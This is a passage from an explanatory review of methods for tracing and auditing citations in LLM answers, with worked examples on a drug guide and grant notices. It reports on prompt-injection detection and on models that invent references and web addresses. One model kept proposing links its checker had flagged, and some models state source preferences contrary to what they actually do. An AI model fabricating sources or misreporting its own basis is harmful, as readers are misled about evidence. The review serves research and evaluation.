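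Each sentence's weight is its score. If the warning in the drug guide raises the probability of the chatbot's statement from 0.6 to 0.9, and nothing else affects it, the warning's score is about 1.8. A sentence about the pharmacy's opening hours should score zero.

In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, 32 runs with randomly chosen sentences deleted were enough to estimate how each of a prompt's 98 sentences affected the answer. Deleting the sentences one at a time would take 98 runs and could miss the effect of duplicates. If two pages contain the same warning, deleting one copy changes little because the other remains. Random deletion removes both copies in about a quarter of the runs, which reveals their joint effect.

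Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models and three sets of tasks. Deleting the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest lowered the probability of the original statement at least as much as deleting those chosen by other methods, such as ranking sentences by their similarity to the statement. They also planted malicious instructions in the prompt, and ContextCite ranked these instructions as the most influential text more than 95% of the time.

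A high score means that a sentence influenced the model's statement, but the sentence may not support it. For example, the sentence about ibuprofen gel would score highly if the model had misread it. Low scores for every sentence suggest that the statement came from the model's parameters. In the warfarin example, the model might generate the warning even without the drug guide, in which case the guide would score close to zero although the chatbot cites it.

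*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) uses a cruder test that doesn't need probabilities. The program removes one document at a time, generates the answer again and compares the words and citations. With ten documents, this takes about 11 runs per question. When asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, a small model cited the documents a person would need to answer. Removing one of the cited documents had little effect, but removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the output.

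This is weaker evidence than it seems. The program counts even a rewording as a change, and it normally calls a document influential if its score is at or above the median for that question, so about half the documents will get this label whatever the model does. It is also a single example. Faizan and Alharthi switched this measurement off when they ran their system on 7,405 questions, because it would have made the run about ten times as expensive.

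### Searching the training data

If the prompt contained no documents, any source must be in the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) is a search tool for the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes all of their training data. Given a finished answer, the tool finds the longest stretches that appear word for word in the training data, keeps those that are long and unusual, and fetches up to ten documents for each. It then merges overlapping matches and ranks the documents by how relevant they are to the conversation. The user sees the answer with the matches highlighted and can open the documents beside it.

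OLMoTrace can quickly search training data of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens because its developers sorted the data in advance. Tracing an average answer takes 4.46 seconds on a machine with 40 terabytes of fast storage. Lack of access is a bigger obstacle than speed or storage, because when a company keeps a model's training data secret, nobody outside the company can run such a search.

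Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matches as causes of the output or as evidence for it. A match for "raises the risk of bleeding" could come from a page about a different drug. The results may also miss the true source, because any change in wording breaks a match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace worked well on short snippets, but on those longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source first far less often than a rival method did. Paraphrased prose would probably cause the same problem.

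Other methods are meant to trace a model's outputs to their causes in training. For example, *TRAK* (2023) estimates which training examples led a model to state a particular fact. But according to Liu and colleagues, these methods had not been scaled up to trillions of tokens.

### Testing whether the model used its source

No single test establishes citation faithfulness, so *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* proposes conditions that any faithful citation must meet. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or get it from somewhere else. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

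The hospital could run the first test by changing "ask your doctor before taking ibuprofen" to "ask your pharmacist" in a private copy of its guide. If the chatbot still refers patients to their doctor and cites the altered page, the advice didn't come from that page. The change should be plausible, because a model that normally follows the guide might still not repeat a claim that conflicts with its training, such as that ibuprofen cures bleeding.

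The paper's second test, on Command R+, involved copying short phrases from the model's answers into other documents. When the model repeated a statement, it cited the document with the copied phrase 12% of the time if that document had been chosen at random. The figure was 57% for documents the model had identified as relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

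Khan and Bhuyan ran their version of this test on a smaller model and showed that such figures can mislead without a comparison run. When they planted words in documents that the model already cited for another sentence, those documents appeared among the citations 79% to 90% of the time. This high rate does not by itself show unfaithfulness, because the figure was 100% without the planted words, since the researchers had selected documents that the model cited. When they counted only citations that moved to the planted words for the same claim, the rate was 11% to 20%.

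Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that even in a properly controlled test, once the words are in the document, a model that cites it may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They have not checked by hand how often this explains their results. They also tested three models further trained to search and answer correctly, and detected no improvement in faithfulness.

### Looking inside the model

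van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, argue that tests on inputs and outputs can't settle whether a citation is faithful, because a model can produce the same text whether it used the document or not. They therefore studied the internal computations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion parameters.

Researchers asked a language model simple factual questions twice each, once with a document in the prompt that contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an irrelevant document of similar structure. They told the model to cite the document only if it was relevant. After the word "Kampala", the model could open a bracket for a citation or end the sentence with a full stop, and the researchers measured how strongly it favoured the bracket.

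They then used activation patching, which means copying the numbers that one part of the model computes in one run into the other run. A part scores 0.5 if copying its numbers shifts the preference halfway from its value in one run to that in the other. Repeating this for many parts shows which ones affect the decision to cite.

No single part of the model controlled citations. Disrupting one component in the middle removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, but copying a single component from the run with the relevant document typically restored only 10% to 30%. The process seemed to begin with matching the name "Uganda" in the document to the same name in the question. The model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences.

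This suggests that the model cites a document largely because it mentions the same thing as the question. A model might therefore cite a page that names warfarin and ibuprofen even if the warning came from the model's parameters. But van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they haven't shown that answering and citing are separate processes. They also studied only one fairly small model, mostly with one document at a time.

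They next tried to correct the citations by strengthening or weakening the parts they had found. Multiplying the output of some parts by 1.2 recovered more than 90% of missing citations and barely affected the answers. Multiplying the output of others by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations but slightly reduced accuracy.

The corrections worked much less well on 6,808 questions that required several documents. The share of answers that cited exactly the right documents rose from 0.1% to 2.4%. With a slightly stronger setting, the number of correct answers with exactly the right citations rose from 4 to 124, still under 2% of the questions. Some answers may have failed only because their citations were in the wrong format, such as "from Document 1".

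Even when the corrections worked, they changed how readily the model cites but not whether it uses the document, so a recovered citation could still be unfaithful. Across the full set of simple questions, strengthening the parts produced more correct citations but also slightly more unwarranted ones.

### How invented references arise

A patient who gets an answer without a link may ask the chatbot for its source. If the chatbot can't retrieve documents, the model generates a reference the same way it generates any other text. It saw many references in training, so it can easily produce the right format, but it can reproduce a particular reference only if the details appeared often enough in the training data.

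*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) describes a case where GPT-4.1, asked for papers on a marketing technique, returned one that doesn't exist. The model seems to have combined authors from one real paper, the start of another paper's title and the name of a real journal, then made up the rest.

Niimi also asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 topics in computer science. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 described real papers with some wrong details, and 17 were invented. Accuracy rose with a paper's citation count, which Niimi used as a rough measure of how often the paper's details appear in the training data. Above about 1,200 citations, the model reproduced references almost word for word. The sample is small, but the result explains why a model may correctly cite a famous paper and invent one on a rare drug interaction.

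Newer models still invent references. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed a reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it without searching the web. Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave invented references. For the five models released in 2026, the latest in May, 35.3% did.

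The rates of invented references ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model. Claude Opus 4.8 did best partly because it declined to give a reference 52.1% of the time. When it did give references, it invented 21.3% of them. Declining is the right response when a model can't produce a reliable reference, but only one other model declined more than 3% of the time.

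Even when the title was real and the identifier led to the right paper, the model listed the authors correctly only 51.7% of the time. When it got them wrong, it usually gave the correct first author and invented the others, so a reader who recognises the first author could easily assume the reference is correct.

### Checking that a reference exists

A program can remove most invented references by looking each one up. For academic papers, it searches databases such as Crossref and OpenAlex for the identifier or title, then compares the authors, journal and year with the record. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) presents a free tool that does this in seconds with three databases. The program should then replace the model's citation details with those from the database, which also corrects any invented co-authors.

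A language model is a poor substitute for a database when checking whether references are valid. In *GhostCite* (2026), GPT-5 judged 100 references, half of them valid, and got only 36 right, compared with about 50 expected from random guessing.

A failed lookup doesn't prove that the reference is invented. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) notes that a database may not have indexed a new paper yet, or may list the published version when the model cites an earlier draft. Its second check therefore searches the live web. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five checking tools and found them useful for early warnings but limited by database gaps and by errors in extracting references from documents. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), the machine-learning conference ICLR used an automated checker on its 2026 submissions and reported a significant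 rate of false alarms. A person should check a failed reference before accusing anyone of inventing it.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, built a tool called urlhealth that requests each web address a model cites. If the page is missing, the tool looks for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. A copy shows that the page once existed. If there is none, the model probably invented the address. In the outputs of ten models that could search the web, between 3% and 13% of addresses had neither a live page nor an archived copy, so search alone doesn't stop a model from inventing addresses if it is free to write its own.

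Rao and colleagues then let three models use a tool to check their own links and replace broken ones. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the paper also gives 1.8% as GPT-5.1's final rate of probably invented addresses, which doesn't fit with the 0.6%. The tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links, often because the site blocks automated visitors. In an earlier trial, the smaller GPT-5-nano used the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had flagged. Having the program, rather than the model, delete any link that fails the check would be safer.

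Deleting an invented reference doesn't show whether the claim is true. If the system removes a fake paper from the warfarin answer, the patient still reads the warning, but without a source. The system can mark the claim as unsourced or search for a real document that supports it. A reference that passes the check may still be irrelevant to the claim, because the check only confirms that the document exists.

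### Choosing a method

When the sources are a hospital's drug guide or an agency's grant notices, the developer controls them and can alter them to test whether the answers change to match. This is harder on the open web, where pages may also move or disappear, so it makes sense to check every address and save a copy of each page. If the model answers from its own knowledge, no method can reliably identify the source, and the system should present any document it finds later as support for the answer, not as its origin.

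| Type of question | How to attach sources | Checks to add | What a link still doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions over a fixed document set | Retrieve passages and cite them while writing; quote word for word where exact wording matters, as with doses | Reject citations to passages outside the prompt; alter test copies of documents before launch; run ContextCite on answers that look suspicious | That the cited passage caused this particular answer |
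| Open web questions | Retrieve pages and cite them while writing; search afterwards for claims that still lack a source | Take addresses from the search results, not from the model; test each one and save a copy of the page | That the page is credible, or that the model used it |
| Questions answered from the model's own knowledge | Mark the answer as unsourced, or search afterwards and label the results as found later; use OLMoTrace to explore possible origins if the training data is public | Look up every reference in a database and delete those that nobody can confirm | Where the model got the claim |

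## Checking whether citations support the claims

Checking whether references exist gives only an upper limit on how many are useful. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (2026) reports that 49.34% of the model's citations to orthopaedic research had entirely correct details, but the graders did not check whether the papers supported the recommendations.

To measure citation support, researchers audit a sample of answers. These audits don't measure citation faithfulness.

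### How an audit works

The auditor collects answers to a set of questions, saves a copy of each cited page, and then works through every answer:

1. Split the answer into claims, and set aside anything that needs no source.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense by itself. "It closes on Friday" becomes "Applications for the grant close on Friday."
3. Extract the text of the pages that the claim cites.
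4. Judge whether those pages support the claim fully, partly or not at all.
5. Count the results and compute the scores.

People can check a few dozen answers by hand. In larger audits, an LLM usually splits the answers into claims and judges whether the citations support them, and people check some of its decisions. *InsightRAG* (2026), which presents a system that writes surveys of scientific papers, includes the full instructions for its judge. The judge must read the whole cited paper, ignore outside knowledge, and not infer support from the title. It must also identify the strongest passage and its page, so a person can quickly check the decision.

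### Citation recall and citation precision

Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang of Stanford introduced the two standard scores in a 2023 audit of AI search engines:

> Citation recall = claims that their citations fully support ÷ claims that need a source
>
> Citation precision = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations

Recall is the share of an answer's claims that a reader can confirm by opening its links, and precision is the share of links that support the claims they're attached to. The funding agency requires 95% of claims to have a supporting link, which sets a minimum for recall.

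Suppose the agency's chatbot gives an answer with ten claims that need a source and eight citations:

| Claim | Citations | What the cited pages contain | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Applications close on Friday | 1 | The same date | Full |
| 2. The largest grant is £20,000 | 1 | The same amount | Full |
| 3. Charities and schools can apply | 2 | One page covers charities, the other covers schools | Full, from both pages together |
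| 4. Applicants need two referees | 1 | The same rule | Full |
| 5. Applicants must apply online | 1 | The same rule | Full |
| 6. The agency replies within six weeks | 1 | "Most" applicants get a reply within six weeks | Partial |
| 7. Late applications go into the next round | 1 | The agency's home page, with nothing on late applications | None |
| 8–10. Claims about budgets, appeals and joint bids | 0 | – | None |

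The citations fully support five of the ten claims, so recall is 50%. Six of the eight citations support their claims, including both citations for claim 3, so precision is 75%.

The developer could raise precision to 100% by deleting the links for claims 6 and 7, but recall would stay at 50%. If the chatbot cited only the notice with the deadline, precision would be 100% and recall 10%. If it instead attached the right page and three irrelevant ones to every claim, recall would be 100% and precision 25%. A reader might then have to open four links to check one claim.

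### Audits of chatbots and research tools

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine AI search and "deep research" tools on 303 questions. Deep research tools run many searches and write a long report. The questions included 168 on debated issues, such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels, and 135 from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

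For each answer, the researchers' program fills in two grids, with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid marks which sources each statement cites, and the other marks which sources support it, according to an LLM judge. The whole audit took about 80,000 of these judgements.

Comparing the grids gives two of the audit's eight measures. "Citation accuracy", or precision, is the share of citations that the judge found supportive. "Citation thoroughness" is the share of all supporting sources that the answer cites in the right place. A claim that cites one of five supporting pages counts in full towards recall but scores only 20% for thoroughness. The other six measures cover unsupported statements, sources listed but never cited, redundant sources, irrelevant statements, one-sided answers and overconfidence.

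The abstract gives citation accuracy of 40% to 80% across systems, but the August 2025 results range more widely. GPT-5 scored 79.1% in deep research mode and 31.4% with ordinary web search, so a good model doesn't guarantee good citations. For Gemini's deep research tool, the results table gives 50.3% but the text gives 40.3%.

Even the best tool, GPT-5's deep research, made about 15 statements per report that none of its listed sources supported. That was 12.5% of the relevant statements, in reports that averaged 142 statements in total. YouChat's deep research tool listed 57 sources per answer on average but never cited two thirds of them.

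Perplexity's deep research tool had a citation accuracy of 58.0%, yet 97.5% of its relevant statements had no support from any listed source. These figures are hard to reconcile, because both can be true only if most of the accurate citations belonged to statements that the judge considered irrelevant, or if a few answers contained most of the accurate citations.

*SourceCheckup*, which Wu and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, automated the same kind of check for medical answers. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), the cited sources failed to fully support 50% to 90% of responses from seven models. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. The figures for whole responses are higher because a response fails if even one statement is unsupported. If each statement had a 95% chance of being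 supported, only 36% of responses with 20 statements would pass.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, had journalists judge AI assistants' answers about news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025), 22 broadcasters from 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The sample was more than 3,000 answers from June and July 2025, according to a companion BBC/EBU toolkit. The journalists found serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, in 31% of answers. Gemini had a significant problem of some kind in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant, largely because of poor sourcing.

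Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the versions of Gemini in these tests. Some 2026 tests of chatbots' news answers measured things other than citation support. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports on whether chatbots repeat foreign propaganda, and *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (Novaknown, 2026) covers which sources they chose. Recent evidence on citation support is better for Google's search summaries.

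### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are summaries that Google's Gemini model writes above the search results, usually with links. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, submitted 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got 7,583 overviews. An LLM compared 98,020 claims with the cited pages. It found support for 89.0% of them, including 4.4% that the pages supported only in more general terms. Another 7.0% didn't appear in any cited page, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with each other about 1.4%. For example, one overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, although a cited page explained that the mission would only loop around it.

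About 42% of the overviews had no unsupported claims. That figure would be roughly 25% if unsupported claims were spread at random, so they must be concentrated in some of the overviews.

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues got a much worse result in September 2026. They submitted 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations, and estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements with citations. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview told the parent to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that advice.

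Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. Citation recall counts these as failures, which lowers the share of supported statements to about 40%. Overviews cited nothing for 17.6% of high-risk questions, compared with 6.4% of low-risk ones.

Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found support for 94.8% of health claims. But they checked only 74 health overviews, all from trending searches, while many of Agnoli and colleagues' questions were long and complicated. The two audits also used different judges. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview supported it, whereas Agnoli and colleagues required support from a page cited for that statement. Agnoli and colleagues' rule is closer to what readers need, because someone checking a claim will probably open the link next to it rather than all eight or so links in the overview.

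Overviews with better support were not more accurate. Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria written by doctors, and found no relationship between these grades and the share of supported statements. Overviews without citations scored about as well as the rest. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compared individual claims, and found that claims that no retrieved page supported were less factual. Checking support may therefore help to identify doubtful claims within an answer, but the share of supported statements is a poor measure of the whole answer's accuracy.

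### Three tests for legal citations

A lawyer can be misled by a citation to a real law if the report leaves out a condition or draws too strong a conclusion. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LegalCiteTrust*, therefore test each citation in Chinese legal research reports in three ways:

- Existence: can the checker find the law and article, or the court case? One report cited a "Public Data Management Regulation" that doesn't appear in any of the legal sources searched.
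- Fidelity: does the report describe the source accurately? One report cited a real judgment and stated that the court had treated a transfer of land rights as a gift contract. In fact, one of the parties had argued this and the court had rejected it.
- Applicability: does the source support the claim? One report claimed that people can't revoke gifts of property in a divorce agreement under the ordinary rule. It cited the article that contains the ordinary rule, which doesn't mention divorce.

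Fidelity here means an accurate description, not citation faithfulness.

Each test gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, except the existence test for court cases, which gives only 0 or 1. Multiplying the three scores gives the citation's trust score. For example, if a report cites a law in force but omits a key condition, and the law supports only part of the claim, the citation gets 1 for existence, 0.5 for fidelity and 0.5 for applicability. Its trust score is then 0.25. A report's trust score is the average of its citations' trust scores.

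Li and colleagues used the tests to improve reports on 72 research tasks. A Qwen model that could search legislation and court cases wrote the original reports, which had an average trust score of 0.743. The score rose to 0.813 when an LLM revised the reports using only the existence results, and to 0.888 when it used the results of all three tests. Existence checks can catch invented laws, but the reviser needs the other two tests to find real laws that the report misdescribes or misapplies.

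Some of the improvement came from cutting citations. With all three tests, the number of court cases cited fell from 146 to 74, and the score for the amount of legal evidence in the reports fell from 0.486 to 0.422. The same checking process gave the reviser feedback and later graded its work, so some of the gain may come from tailoring the revisions to that process.

Reports with more references tended to have lower trust scores. GPT-5 cited about two sources per report and scored 0.858, while Qwen's deep research system cited about 19 and scored 0.716. Across nine setups, the rank correlation between the number of references and the trust score was −0.92, though four of the nine used the same Qwen model.

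Li and colleagues explain that every additional reference is another opportunity for error, but trust is an average, so the extra references can only have lowered it by being worse than the others. When the Qwen model gained access to court cases as well as legislation, the number of cases it cited rose from 2 to 146 and trust fell from 0.795 to 0.743. The average scores imply a trust score of about 0.8 for legislation, with or without access to cases, but only about 0.5 for cases. Cases are harder to cite well because the report has to get the facts and the court's reasoning right, not just the wording of a rule.

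Like precision, the trust score can be high when a system cites very little. A report with no citations automatically gets a 1. The legal product Farui had the highest trust score in the main comparison, 0.913, but its reports covered only about 40% of what the tasks required. Li and colleagues' final score therefore adds coverage and legal evidence, then multiplies the sum by trust, which puts Farui last.

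### How far to believe the judge

Auditors usually test an LLM judge by comparing some of its decisions with people's. Agnoli and colleagues used HallOumi, an open-source model that classifies statements as supported or unsupported. Its labels matched people's on 81 of 100 statements. It labeled 16 of the other 19 as unsupported when people considered them supported.

When auditors know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct the result:

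> Corrected support rate = (observed rate − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

Here *s* is the share of supported statements that the judge accepts, and *f* is the share of unsupported statements that it wrongly accepts. People considered 67 of the 100 statements supported, and HallOumi accepted 51 of these, so *s* is 76.1%. It also accepted 3 of the other 33, so *f* is 9.1%. Correcting the observed rate of 47.1% with these values gives the 56.7% that Agnoli and colleagues report. But 100 statements are too few for a precise correction, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 69%.

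The evidence for DeepTRACE's judge is weaker. Its decisions correlated with people's at 0.62 on 100 checks, but a correlation doesn't show whether the judge was too strict or too lenient. The default judge was GPT-5, which was also one of the models being tested.

Xu and colleagues' judge agreed with people on 98 of 100 decisions. However, the people looked at the same references that the program had matched to each claim, so they could have missed relevant text elsewhere. When the program split 100 overviews into claims, it extracted 1,379 claims but missed 273 facts, which the judge never checked.

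People don't always agree with each other either. When Li and colleagues' judge labelled whether legal reports described legislation accurately, it matched their main expert 88% of the time, while a second expert matched the main expert 80% of the time. The main expert had helped to write the judging rules, which may explain why the judge came closer than the second expert. An auditor should measure how often people disagree, because this limits what the auditor can conclude from a judge's score.

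### Pages that auditors can't read

Auditors can't check whether a page supports a claim if the page is behind a paywall, blocks automated visitors or no longer exists. DeepTRACE excluded the web addresses that returned an error, about 15% of the total. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) describes another audit that couldn't extract text from 27.1% of cited addresses. Leaving such pages out can inflate the score of a chatbot that cites dead links, but counting them as failures lowers the score of one that cites good subscription journals.

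How a study counts claims whose sources it did not collect can change the result considerably. Xu and colleagues did not collect text from social media and video sites, so they counted any claim that depended on those sites as unsupported. If all of those claims were supported, the share of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

Pages can also change between the answer and the audit. Xu and colleagues found support for only 48% of claims in their climate category, mostly because the overviews gave current temperatures and forecasts, and the weather sites had new figures by the time the program visited them, sometimes days later. Saving each page when the chatbot answers would avoid most of these false failures. For pages that remain unreadable, the auditor can report two scores, one that leaves them out and one that counts them as failures.

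### Partial support and claims with several sources

Whether partial support counts can affect measured citation accuracy more than the choice of model does. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three recent models on unsolved biomedical questions and checked 4,649 citations to real papers. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases and partly supported it in 46.7%, so accuracy is 37% if only full support counts and 84% if partial support also counts. The remaining 15.9% of citations were to the wrong paper, although the figure was 10.6% with a different LLM judge.

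The results of small audits also depend on whether partial support counts. In *SurveyGraph* (2026), 15 of 24 cited sentences had full support and 7 had partial support. The paper reports the combined figure of 91.7%, but the figure for full support alone is 62.5%.

An auditor can also get the wrong answer by judging each source separately. In the grant example, neither page fully supports the claim that charities and schools can apply, but together they do. DeepTRACE's grid records support from one source at a time, so a statement that needs two pages may count as unsupported. Xu and colleagues avoided this by giving the judge all of an overview's cited pages at once.

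These rules alone can change the scores for the grant answer:

| Rule | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Full support only, judging each page separately | 40% | 50% |
| Full support only, judging a claim's pages together | 50% | 75% |
| Full or partial support, judging a claim's pages together | 60% | 88% |

For a contract, the middle rule makes the most sense. "Most applicants get a reply within six weeks" doesn't support a promise that everyone will, and someone who plans around that date may still be waiting for a reply. To score precision when a claim has several citations, the auditor can accept a page if it fully supports the claim by itself or if the claim loses full support without it. Under this test, both pages in the grant example count, but an irrelevant third page would not.

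## Showing how far a source and an answer can be believed

A chatbot that takes the grant deadline from a consultancy's outdated copy of the notice can still have perfect citation recall and precision. Those scores don't measure how credible the page is or how likely the answer is to be right. An interface can show users some information about both.

### How people judge a web page

Researchers have studied source credibility since at least 1951, and *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) summarises some of their findings. People make general assumptions about types of source, for instance that a government office knows its own deadlines. They also judge sources by reputation, which they may infer from a newspaper's circulation or an account's follower count. The style of the message also affects their judgement.

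These judgements depend on the topic. In the 1951 study, Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, although people often trust a newspaper over an individual.

Readers can apply this knowledge to a page of search results, because they see several publishers side by side and choose which to open. An AI assistant chooses for them and merges the pages into one answer. Xu and colleagues' audit of Google's AI Overviews cites a randomised field experiment in which the overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%.

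The merged answer has one style, whether a sentence comes from the funding agency or a forum, so the reader can no longer use style to tell the sources apart. Merging can also hide disagreement between sources. An applicant who saw a Friday deadline on three sites and a Monday deadline on the agency's would probably investigate, but one who reads only "Applications close on Friday" has no reason to.

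### Which source wins when two disagree

Schuster and colleagues tested how the name of a source affects a model's choice between conflicting facts. They used fictional people, buildings, events and other things, so the models couldn't use their training to settle a conflict. From 373 of these they made 7,440 pairs of tables that differed in a single detail, such as a date of birth. The sources, also fictional, were government agencies, newspapers, social media users and private individuals.

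They gave each pair to 13 open-weight models, which have 3 to 72 billion parameters and which anyone can download. The prompt contained both tables, a question and two possible answers. The researchers measured how much adding the sources changed the probability of each answer. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 50% without sources, and 70% once the prompt attributes A to a government agency and B to a social media user. Its preference for the agency is 20 percentage points. Models tend to favour an option because of its position, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders.

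All 13 models preferred information with a source to information labelled "No source available". In the overall ranking, government agencies came first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both types of institution to both types of individual. They all favoured newspapers with higher circulations and social media users with more followers.

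Repeating a fact could reverse this ranking, and the repetition mattered much more than the number of sources behind it. When two social media users each supplied a table with the same fact and a government agency supplied one that contradicted it, every model switched to the social media version. The average shift was 34 points. When the researchers put both users' names above a single table, the models stayed with the agency, and the shift was only 6 points. When one user's table appeared twice, the shift was 30 points.

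People have a similar weakness, known as the illusory truth effect. They rate a statement as more accurate after hearing it just once, even if it is false. A chatbot could give more weight to several copies of last year's notice than to the agency's current one.

Schuster and colleagues next instructed the models to identify which sources support each answer and assess their credibility. The instruction ended, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." It moved the models back towards the more credible source, and it worked better when one user's table appeared twice than when two users agreed. But in most cases it didn't restore the original ranking.

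Further training worked better. The researchers took Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models in the study, and trained it to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when the table appeared once. The only sources in the training data were newspapers and private individuals, while the test used government agencies and social media users. They also added a prompt about credibility.

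With both changes, the effect of repeating an unsourced fact that conflicted with a government agency's fell from 45.9 to 9.55 points, a cut of 79.2%. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. When the repeated fact came from a social media user, the effect fell by 78.3%. These results come from one small model and combine training with a prompt, so they don't show how much the training would achieve alone or whether a large model would respond as well.

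The experiment also differs from ordinary chatbot use. The models had to choose an answer without reasoning step by step, whereas a chatbot can report both dates and explain the conflict. A separate test added a third option, "Can't be answered". Most models seldom chose it, although the prompt gave them too little information to settle the question, and 11 of 13 still ranked the sources in the same order. All the facts were in English and equally plausible. Newer models may behave differently.

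A developer can't find out how a model weighs sources by asking it. Schuster and colleagues asked models which of two sources was more credible, and compared the replies with the models' choices between conflicting facts. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the replies showed a stronger preference in the same direction as the choices, but in 38 they showed a clear preference in the opposite direction. The developer has to test the model by putting conflicting documents, including duplicates, in the prompt.

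Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that removing duplicates before they reached the model would have solved the problem in this experiment. Real collections are harder to clean up because copies may be worded differently, and two pages that agree may come from people who checked the fact separately, which is a good reason to believe it.

### Which sources AI search selects

A model can only weigh the pages its search returns. To judge Google's selection, Xu and colleagues used an index that combines expert and public ratings of news sites into a score from 0 to 1. Reuters scores 1.0, the *New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. Pages cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.732, against 0.611 for the ordinary results on the first page. The cited pages had the higher average in all 19 topic categories.

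The index had no score for about 40% of the overviews' citations and half of the ordinary results. These unscored sources were mainly social media platforms and companies' own sites. YouTube was cited most often, with 5.5% of citations, and Facebook and Instagram were also in the top five. About 30% of the cited domains did not appear on the first page of ordinary results.

Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, reached a less favourable conclusion. In December 2025 they submitted 11,500 queries to Google Search and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and collected the AI Overviews that appeared. Both AI systems were less likely than ordinary search to use popular websites or those of governments and educational institutions, and more likely to use sites that Google owns. On sensitive topics such as politics, they relied on less credible sources. On average, an overview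 and the ordinary results for the same query had only 18% of their sources in common.

Both studies may be right about what they measured. More than half of Xu and colleagues' searches were about sports, whereas Grossman and colleagues included shopping, local services and debates. A well-rated news site can also raise the average score while replacing a government page. That would be worse for someone who wants a grant deadline, because the agency's own page is the authority on the date.

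Publishers' decisions also affect which sources are cited. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews were less likely to cite websites that block Google's AI crawler, even though Google could still access their content. A reader might assume that a reputable newspaper is missing because it hasn't covered the subject, when the reason could be a dispute over payment or traffic.

Some of the pages that AI search engines cite are AI-generated. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, submitted 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They extracted text from 19,154 of the 26,266 cited pages and ran it through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text. Pangram flagged about 16% of these pages. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

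These figures are probably too low. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts from a standard test. But it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material, assuming all of those articles were AI-generated. Allaham and Diakopoulos chose a cautious detector to avoid wrongly accusing human writers of using AI.

An AI-generated page may be correct, and a person may have checked it, but readers can mistake it for independent confirmation of a chatbot's answer. A model may have written the page from the same outdated notices that the chatbot retrieves, in which case the two agree because they share a source. Blocking a few notorious sites wouldn't help much, since 97% of the flagged pages came from outside the 25 most frequently cited domains.

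### What an interface can show about a source

A link with only a web address leaves the reader to work out who is behind a page. An interface can show more:

- The publisher: who is responsible for the page, and whether it is the original or a copy.
- The date: when the publisher last updated the page, and which year or version of a rule it covers.
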